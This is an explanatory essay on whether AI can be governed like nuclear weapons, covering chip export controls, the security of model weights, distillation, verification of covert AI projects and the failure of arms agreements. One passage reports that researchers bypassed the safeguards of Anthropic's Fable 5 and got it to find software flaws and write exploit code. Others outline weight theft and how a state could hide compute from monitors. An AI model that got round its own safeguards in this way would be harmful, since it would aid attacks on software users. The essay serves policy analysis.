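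Chip controls can therefore delay a rival, but they never permanently deny it anything. Suppose the leader has 16 times as much training compute as its rival, compute on both sides grows fivefold a year, and better methods make each side's compute three to six times as effective each year. By a rough calculation, the rival would reach the leader's present level in ten months to a year. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, that a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of about 13 months.

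Heffernan also reports that a rival can recover about half of that lead through *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation gets around the chip controls entirely, since the rival needs only access to the leader's model. A rival that stole the leader's weights would not have to train its own model.

A lead of six months to a year could matter, even though it is much shorter than the decades that nuclear controls have lasted. If AI sped up military research tenfold, as some forecasters imagine, a one-year lead would amount to ten years of research at the old pace.

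### Renting chips and spreading them out

A company that cannot import chips can rent them abroad. Renting was generally legal for Chinese firms until November 2026, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures do not include it. The Standard's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

Renting defeats some of the technical safeguards that supporters of chip controls propose. A location check, for example, would only confirm that a rented chip was in Malaysia, where its owner was allowed to keep it. Controls on renting depend on knowing who the customer is, so the November rule requires data centres and exporters to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A shell company can hide that, just as it can hide the buyer of a smuggled chip. However, the owner of a rented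 chip can cut off the user, which nobody can do once a chip has been smuggled into China.

Developers might also spread training over many sites. Each site could then be small enough to escape attention, though developers would still need as many chips in total. But chips must constantly exchange results during training, and distance slows that exchange. Even within one data centre, an Nvidia chip communicates about nine times faster with chips in its own rack than with those in other racks.

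China is working on linking distant data centres. According to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by a data-centre services company, a Chinese network that opened in December 2025 connects 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single site. A leading model trained across several cities would be much stronger evidence than this claim. The November rule partly covers the tactic, because its threshold applies to the combined power of linked data centres, but it would be hard to enforce, especially inside a country that hides its data centres.

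### The dispute over the uranium analogy

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against treating chips like uranium. It compares nuclear controls to an export cartel, which must control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition. The article argues that AI has no equivalent because smugglers move chips, Chinese companies will eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

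The article also notes that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes gradually more useful as it improves, so a state denied the best model can still do a great deal with the next best. If freely available models are good enough for intelligence work, logistics and autonomous weapons, armies will have little reason to hoard restricted chips. The article instead favors relying on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely available technology.

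Defenders of the controls reply that the best models matter most. Feith argues that scale is increasingly an advantage in frontier AI, since companies with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's chip shortage to worsen because demand there is growing faster than supply.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give a country "a window of time" before competitors catch up, and few defenders claim that chips will stay scarce forever. Their disagreement is largely factual, about how long the control lasts and for which capabilities.

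The evidence on hardware currently favors those who think chips can serve as a chokepoint. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, though AI Frontiers had called the dominance of a few firms temporary more than a year earlier. Advanced chips may be harder to copy than the equipment for making bomb material. Kemp found that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, and such a centrifuge is good enough to make material for a bomb. China, by contrast, still cannot match TSMC despite spending heavily on its chip industry.

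The critics have a stronger argument about what the chips can do. Nuclear inspectors can keep using 25 kg of uranium-235 as their measure of the amount needed for a bomb because the physics does not change. If that amount fell sixfold every year, it would be under 120 grams after three years, and safeguards would be hopeless. Controls on AI chips face roughly this problem, because the computing power needed for any fixed capability, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen, keeps falling. The controls work much better against capabilities that keep growing with scale, such as running as many AI researchers as a national weapons laboratory employs.

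Chip controls are therefore best suited to delaying the spread of a new dangerous capability. At the rates above, the delay might be a year or less for China and around three years for a group with a few hundred chips. Governments would have to use that time to prepare defences or agree on limits on the weapons themselves. Arms control talks often take longer, so they would probably have to begin before the capability existed.

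## Whether AI model weights can be kept secure

A group that steals a finished AI model does not need the chips used to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words. Chip controls therefore lose much of their effect if weights leak, at least against anyone who wants to use the model on a small scale.

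### What a thief gets

Nuclear inspectors calculate a material balance to detect missing uranium. The same calculation would not detect a theft of model weights, because the owner still has the weights after a thief copies them. Running a model does not use up its weights either, and one copy can produce any number of others. Inspectors can weigh and remove the uranium a state gives up, but nobody can prove that a state has deleted its last copy of a file.

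Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner has to notice the copying while it happens. Large files make this easier because they take longer to copy, and the weights of leading models already took up terabytes in 2024. Suppose a model fills two terabytes and hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second. Copying the whole model would take about 23 days, and at a hundredth of that speed it would take more than six years. But a company with millions of customers also needs bandwidth to send them the model's answers. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly over whether such limits work and whether they would disrupt legitimate use.

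Thefts can also stay secret for a long time. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The small number of known leaks of leading models is therefore only mildly reassuring. RAND counted one certain case and one arguable one, citing models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

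A stolen model is of limited use, though, without the chips to run it, and running thousands of copies for a research programme takes a lot of chips. The copy also becomes outdated as its owner trains better models. To keep up, the thief must steal again or learn the owner's methods, which may be even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such methods and notes that some methods could leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen.

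### Five levels of security

For the 2024 study, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribery to an armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last and includes all the measures from the levels below.

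| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
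| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone |

SL4 is the first level meant to stop intelligence agencies. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for criminals and terrorists but feasible for states. States may also know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. A company at SL4 can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and may have to rearrange its data centres. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

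The experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but not about the highest. Some thought that the measures in SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. Some also insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. A government that relied on keeping weights secret would therefore have trouble judging how well it was protecting them.

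### What the companies say

AI companies do not publicly state which of RAND's security levels they meet, according to *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights. The speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which SL2 forbids, but that this was becoming less common.

Anthropic's safety policy is the closest thing to a public answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy as saying that the company's "ASL-3" standard is meant to provide strong protection against most attackers, including criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covers state-sponsored hackers only if they use broad techniques that do not single out a target. This is roughly equivalent to SL3. The company expected to need protection from states later, especially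 if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

Outside assessments are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says their current best practices do not reach SL5. The 2026 article also describes a reported breach at Anthropic that April, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. This was less serious than a theft of weights, because a company can cut off an unauthorised user but cannot recall a stolen copy.

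### Security against terrorists or against states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang aim to keep weights from terrorists, not from a rival superpower. That requires about security level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale, which the leading companies may already have. Their proposed deterrence also relies on states spying on one another's AI projects, so security that stopped every spy could make rivals more nervous.

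Others think that SL3 is far too low. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has published a proposal, written by contributors to the RAND study, for a national "sprint" to reach SL5. They worry about sophisticated state hackers and about weaker attackers who will become more capable by using AI. A separate 2026 IFP report recommends that American defence and intelligence agencies help write common guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. The report aims to extend the American lead so that the government has more time and leverage to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research.

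The disagreement is partly about whether terrorists or states are the more important threat, but the two are hard to separate. If AI makes ordinary hackers better, stopping terrorists will eventually take more than SL3. Terrorists could also steal a model from any state that had stolen it. That state would have good reason to guard its copy, but might not guard it as well as the original owner did. Security against states therefore has some value even for a strategy aimed only at terrorists, and it is essential for an agreement between major powers about who may hold a model.

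### Models that anyone can download

Good security makes no difference to *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that guarding particular copies has no value once a model is public. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone with the weights could also widely distribute a version without safeguards.

How much the security of model weights matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the gap at about three months on average. If it is still that short, even perfect security at the companies with closed models would keep a typical new capability scarce for only about three months. The gap could be longer for dangerous skills, and it will grow if the developers of open models fall further behind or stop publishing their best work. But diplomats usually need much longer than three months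 to negotiate an agreement.

American law does little to stop the publication of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that included export controls on the weights of some advanced models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the next administration declined to enforce that rule, then removed the control on weights in the November 2026 rule that tightened controls on chips. Controls on American exports would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its own model. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on releasing the most dangerous weights, which would need China's consent, so this part of the chokepoint strategy depends on a treaty.

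### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation does not require access to the weights, because a rival only has to ask the model a great many questions and train its own model on the answers. It can recover about half of a leader's advantage, according to the estimate Heffernan reports. RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 methods, though most of its experts were very uncertain about how well attacks specific to AI would work.

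A company can limit how many questions each customer asks and block suspicious ones, and RAND recommends both measures at SL3. But the company makes its money by selling answers, and a distiller's questions may look much like any other customer's. IFP wants American regulators, prosecutors and Congress to help companies fight distillation. A company could prevent distillation completely by keeping a model for internal use, but it would lose the income from selling access.

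### The order to restrict Anthropic's models

Governments can also control who uses a model that a company keeps on its own computers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners who defend computer systems. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence.

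The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. The order applied worldwide, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that an administration official blamed the company's response to such concerns, calling it reckless.

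Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later tested eight other models, and all could write the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order kept foreigners from a skill they could get from a Chinese company.

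Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

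On 26 June Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless requests more often. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the restrictions, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

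The order showed that a government can close this chokepoint. With one letter, Lutnick cut off two of the world's most capable models within hours, which no government could do to a model that people had already downloaded. But the restriction was crude. Sobhan reports that some European politicians called the American power a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI. Britain reacted similarly in 1947, after Congress ended nuclear cooperation. If more countries build leading models for this reason, the United States will control a smaller share of them.

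### How leaks affect agreements

Suppose two governments agree not to train any model above a certain size, and inspectors check this by watching large groups of chips. The agreement limits how capable the best model can be, but not how many states and groups have it. If the model's weights leaked from either country, dozens of others that had never trained a model could get them. Running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training the model, so inspectors looking for large training runs could easily miss those copies.

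Inspections may also conflict with the security of the weights, because a foreign inspector inside a data centre could be a spy. The stricter RAND levels are designed to keep such people away. Vladimir Putin raised a similar objection in 2023 when he refused to let American inspectors into Russian nuclear sites. IFP recommends developing verification technology and building a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. This would help most if inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing without access to the weights.

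The risk of theft also reduces what the leading country can bargain with. If it is 12 months ahead and its weights are secure, it can spend six months testing its next model for dangers and still be ahead. If its rival has an even chance of stealing the current model, the expected lead is only six months, and the leader may feel it can't spare the time. The rival also has less reason to accept limits in exchange for access to a model it expects to steal.

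It is less clear whether leaks would intensify a race. A company or government has less reason to spend billions on a model if a rival will soon have it too. But a stolen model quickly becomes outdated, so the victim can regain its lead by training the next one sooner. *AI Security Priorities* expects theft to make racing worse, which seems right if the leader's main fear is falling behind. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state might sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres if it feared the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Theft might prevent such an attack, because a state with its own copy of the rival's model would have less to fear.

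Agreements on particular weapons survive a leak of model weights better than limits on access to AI do. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that steals a model is still forbidden to make a nerve agent with its help. However, more people would be able to break the rule, and terrorists would ignore it.

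## Whether covert programmes can be found in time

Only the risk of discovery stops a government that intends to break an agreement in secret, whether the agreement bans nerve agents or limits AI chips. Discovery also has to come early enough for other governments to act. How early depends on the *breakout time*, which is how long a state needs to gain the forbidden capability once it decides to break a limit. If foreign governments find a secret enrichment plant a year before it opens, they have time for diplomacy or sanctions, but if it has already made enough uranium for several bombs, they may have to accept another nuclear power.

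### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections throughout the 1980s. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, largely with calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had used for its first bombs and later abandoned as inefficient. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, but they checked only the material that Iraq had declared, while secret work went on in other buildings nearby. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that safeguards largely failed to detect the programme until 1991.

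Inspectors uncovered Iraq's covert nuclear weapons programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The ceasefire terms let them go almost anywhere, and a defector and foreign intelligence agencies told them where to look. In June 1991 they photographed calutrons, which are used to enrich uranium, leaving a military site on lorries while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq had not yet made enough material for a bomb. Even with their new powers, the inspectors did not learn until 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, that Iraq had planned in 1990 to make a bomb quickly from safeguarded reactor fuel.

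### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. The convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

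In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Within a year American officials publicly raised the possibility of a violation, but they could not visit the site to prove it. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. Much stronger evidence came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. By then it had lasted nearly as long as the convention and had developed weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox.

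### Iran's enrichment plants

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building a nuclear plant at Natanz, which turned out to be for enrichment. Iran had been working on centrifuges in secret since the 1980s. Once inspectors knew where to look, they found further evidence themselves. In 2003 they took swabs at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric and found particles of enriched uranium, although Iran had refurbished the building. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with undeclared nuclear material.

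In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building a second uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for some time, and Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency about it only days before the announcement. Neither this plant nor the first had begun enriching uranium when it was publicly revealed.

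### Who gave the warning, and how early

In all of these cases, the first warning came from defectors, exiles or intelligence agencies rather than routine inspections. This seems to be common. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. But inspectors have sometimes detected cheating themselves. In 1992 they analysed samples from North Korea's plutonium plant and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

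The discoveries left other governments very different amounts of time to respond. For Natanz and Fordow, they had years. They learned of Iraq's programme before it produced a bomb, but only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost. They discovered the Soviet programme far too late to prevent the weapons. These are only the programmes that came to light, so we cannot infer from them how often states escape notice.

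How easily inspectors can find a covert programme depends partly on what it has to build. Allison and Herzog point out that making bomb material takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, whereas a state can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of finding the material than the bomb, which favours controlling inputs. A biological weapons plant, by contrast, can look much like a vaccine factory.

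Allison and Herzog think secret nuclear programmes may become harder to find. Technologies that could help a state build a bomb, including AI that can replace scarce experts, improve quickly because companies develop them for other customers, while detection has tended to improve in jumps after crises. Their model starts with a score of 20 for the ability to hide a programme and 50 for the ability to detect one, and subtracts the second from the first. Secret programmes become likely to succeed if the result, now −30, rises above zero. The starting scores, and so detection's current advantage, are assumptions. The model is therefore useful for comparing policies but cannot predict when that advantage will end.

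### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to the discoveries in Iraq. It requires a state to report its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research and its trade in specialised equipment, along with activities that need no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Analysts can compare these reports and ask, for example, why a country makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant.

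Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. To resolve a question, they can also ask to visit other places and take swabs. The protocol does not let them search anywhere they like, and states can refuse to join it. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it.

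### What inspectors lost sight of in Iran

Inspectors can also lose knowledge they once had. When Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, the IAEA could no longer track the centrifuges Iran was making. Inspectors still measured Iran's enriched uranium, and the agency estimated that the country had about 441 kg enriched to 60% when Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the agency counts as a significant quantity, though Iran would have to enrich it further to reach the level weapon designers prefer.

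American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. Iran suspended cooperation in early July, and the inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged facilities but not to the bombed enrichment plants. Iran had also declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit when the attacks began. In early 2026 the agency still could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, although it normally checks such material every month.

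The bombing destroyed equipment, but it also led Iran to end the inspections that could have shown what survived. Iran's enriched uranium and the centrifuges it had made since 2021 were still unaccounted for. A small hidden plant would need both, and would be much harder to find than Natanz.

### How states could look for hidden AI projects

No state has yet had to find a secret AI project under a treaty, so the evidence on AI consists mostly of proposals. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), states can use satellites and intelligence to estimate how much a rival is investing in chips and electricity without its cooperation. They cannot reliably learn what the rival's chips are computing this way, so checking a rule about training would need the rival's help.

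Baker and colleagues divide the work into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that companies are using their declared chips as they say, and that nobody has a large undeclared supply. A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so a system that inspects declared data centres perfectly but never looks for hidden ones will probably fail. Each method contributes something different:

| Method | What it can reveal | Main limit |
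|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Where each chip is and who owns it | Chips sold before the records began |
| Power and heat | How hard a site's chips are working, and where large sites are | Too coarse to catch small violations |
| Satellite images | New buildings and cooling equipment | Cannot show what the chips are doing |
| Inspections | What is inside a particular building | Someone has to suspect the building first |
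| Monitoring built into chips or attached to them | Whether the chips did the work their owner declared | Needs years of development |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | Any violation, without the suspect's consent | Hard for other countries to check |

Inspectors would keep chip records accurate by following random samples of chips from factory to destruction. They could then look for missing chips, much as Nvidia's count of the processors at Megaspeed's data centres revealed a gap of about 50,000.

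Power meters would help at declared sites. If a company reported a training run that should take 60 days at full power, but the meters recorded 90 days' worth, it would have to account for the other 30. Inspectors could also rerun random parts of the reported training on computers they trusted, to see whether they got the same results. For undeclared sites, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest infrared satellite images, because thousands of chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. They also propose checking customs and financial records for unexplained purchases.

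Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and inspections useful but not sufficient, since a determined state could conceal a site from both. They put more trust in six methods that can cover both tasks. Three would monitor the chips, using security features inside them, devices that record the data passing between them, or sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think each of the six could provide substantial evidence by itself with enough development.

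The technical methods are not ready. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's hardware after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. States could use methods that rely on people much sooner. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a large secret project would involve many people who might talk.

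Money could encourage whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues cite three who reported the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch and received $83 million in awards. But a state can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know about a secret project, so whistleblowers may provide less warning when states need it most.

### The estimate that 98.5% of chips could be found

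In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these chips are in data centres too large to hide. Investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and auditors at the few chip factories would track new production.

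If a state had 10 million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000. That is about as many as CNAS thinks smugglers brought into China in 2024, and 200 times the number of H100s that triggers the American rule on remote access. It is also more than enough to train a leading model today. The argument is therefore that a hidden project would be slow rather than harmless. The group calculates that it would need more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and so gain a decisive military advantage.

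The AI Futures Project gives part of its reasoning in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026). Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If every tenfold cut has the same effect, a project with 1.5% of a state's chips (about a 67-fold cut) would be about 26 times slower. Work that would take the state six months with all its chips would then take the project 13 years, or about 5 or 22 years at the ends of the range. This rough extrapolation shows how a decade could be a reasonable central estimate without being a safe minimum.

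The result also depends heavily on what the 1.5% is a share of. In the discussion below that post, a reader quotes the group's supplement on covert projects, which estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the *world's* AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. China has about a tenth of the world total. If that share held, 1.4% of the world's compute would be about 14% of China's own, and by the same arithmetic six months of work would take little more than two years. This calculation uses the pessimistic end of the estimate and does not allow for the chance of finding the project later.

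Several other assumptions have to hold. Both governments must let foreign auditors into chip factories and data centres, and the audits must be competent. The hidden project must not be able to steal a better model's weights or learn much from its answers, although keeping weights from a major power is very difficult. It must also still need specialised chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* is reassuring on this last point, reporting that the largest training run spread across scattered computers reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used advanced AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training a leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no state could use in secret.

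Critics worry most about better algorithms. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, the group's announcement of the plan, one reader argues that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so a small hidden stock of chips would be enough. The plan tries to prevent this by restricting some kinds of algorithmic research and letting AI improve mainly through more computing power, which a hidden project would lack. Another participant estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress works only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* similarly finds that small training runs have gained much less from this progress than large ones. But a single advance that works at small scale could defeat the plan. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such a deal becomes impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI.

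The AI Futures Project says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially unsure. Its estimate also covers only the danger of an intelligence explosion. A hidden project might be decades away from one but still have enough chips to run thousands of copies of an existing model and use them to develop a new weapon. For an agreement meant to limit weapons, that could be the more important violation, and the project could begin it on the first day.

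### How the chance of detection adds up

Even a search with modest odds can succeed if it has enough time. Suppose inspectors have three methods, and each has a 20% chance of finding a hidden project in any year. The project escapes each method with a probability of 80%. If the methods are independent, so that one method's failure has no bearing on the others, the chance of escaping all three is:

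0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The project therefore has a 51% chance of lasting one year undetected, and its chance of lasting three years is 0.512³, or about 13%. The estimate of a decade matters so much to Plan A because a project that needed ten years to become dangerous would have about one chance in 800 of staying undetected that long, while one that needed two years would have about one in four.

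Unfortunately, the methods may fail together. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, giving each method a 40% chance of finding them every year, and the other half leave no clues at all. The average is still 20%, but the chance of escape looks very different:

| Years | One method | Three independent methods | Three methods, half of projects leaving no clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 51% | 61% |
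| 2 | 64% | 26% | 52% |
| 3 | 51% | 13% | 51% |
| 5 | 33% | 4% | 50% |

After the first two years, inspectors in the last column have found nearly all the careless projects, and searching for longer barely helps.

The ways of detecting a covert programme are probably not fully independent. Inspectors often choose a building because of a satellite image or a tip, so if those sources miss a site, the inspectors probably will too. Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all depend on how many people know the secret, so a state that keeps its team small weakens all three. The chances of detection in different years are not independent either, because a project that has stayed hidden for three years is probably better hidden than most.

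Baker and colleagues describe their six methods as largely independent and note that they can also reinforce one another. A state that tampers with the monitoring on its chips, for example, needs engineers to do it, and any of them might report it. Governments could test whether the methods fail together or reinforce each other by asking teams of experts to hide a practice project from inspectors, as companies already hire hackers to test their security.

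Detection also has to lead to action. An unexplained power reading might come from a secret training run or a faulty meter, and governments could argue about it for years, as they did about the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and if necessary demand that the data centre stop work during the investigation. These steps use up some of the time gained by early detection.

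### One broad search or several narrow ones

A search for the inputs to weapons can help enforce limits on several weapons at once. Inspectors who find a secret enrichment plant do not need to know whether the uranium was for a missile warhead or a bomb dropped from an aircraft. Finding 150,000 hidden chips could likewise stop work on a cyberweapon, a pathogen and a new submarine sensor. Under separate agreements, each weapon would need its own inspectors, who would have to know what that weapon looked like.

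For AI, the broader search may also be easier. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, because the devices move around and armies keep their workings secret. But once a weapon no longer depends on data-centre chips, inspectors have to look for the weapon itself.

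The broader search affects many more people who have done nothing wrong. An inspector looking for nerve agents can leave hospitals, banks and film studios alone, but any of these may use AI chips. The critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) warns that the monitoring in Plan A would make it technically simple for governments to read almost everything people ask an AI. The plan includes some privacy protections, but the reviewer thinks governments could easily drop them and keep the rest of the plan.

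The AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be a greater danger under most of the alternatives, and that the plan could still work if it protected the privacy of much more everyday AI use. Baker and colleagues would monitor only operations that use thousands of chips for months, and would let inspectors learn little more than whether an operation followed the rules. These limits would leave most users unmonitored for now, but inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers as AI training became more efficient.

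## Why arms control agreements break down

Inspections catch cheating, but they also bring a rival's officials into a country's factories and bases. A government that worries about what they might see may refuse an agreement it would otherwise want, or stop cooperating with one it has signed. Other agreements fail even though the parties are clearly complying. A country may shift its spending to weapons the agreement doesn't cover, face a threat that did not exist when it signed, or elect leaders who dislike the deal.

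### Inspections that reveal too much

Two rivals that both arm themselves often end up poorer and no safer, so both could gain by agreeing not to. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) add to this explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, but that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that could help the rival win a war.

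In a mathematical model of two states, the first can arm in secret. The second can respond with an attack, sanctions or weapons of its own, or it can reward restraint by offering a better share of whatever the two are disputing. A deal has to be transparent enough for the second state and safe enough for the first.

It is transparent enough if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the small discount that the model applies to future rewards, this means:

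[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, *τ* is the chance that the other side detects the attempt, *G* is what the cheating state gains from the new weapons, and *k* is what the attempt costs. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war. The term in square brackets is the chance that the cheating becomes known, either because the other side detects it or because the cheating state finishes the weapons and reveals them.

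Suppose *λ* is 20%, *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. The right-hand side is then 5, so cheating must have at least a 50% chance of being discovered, which requires a detection rate of 37.5%. If the cheater could arm faster, raising *λ* to 30%, the other side would need a detection rate of about 71%.

Sometimes satellites and spies can meet this standard without help from the state they are watching. Otherwise, that state has to admit inspectors, which is safe only if the inspectors don't learn so much that their government would rather attack than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But when inspections reveal a lot, one side may need more access than the other can safely give, and then no deal is possible.

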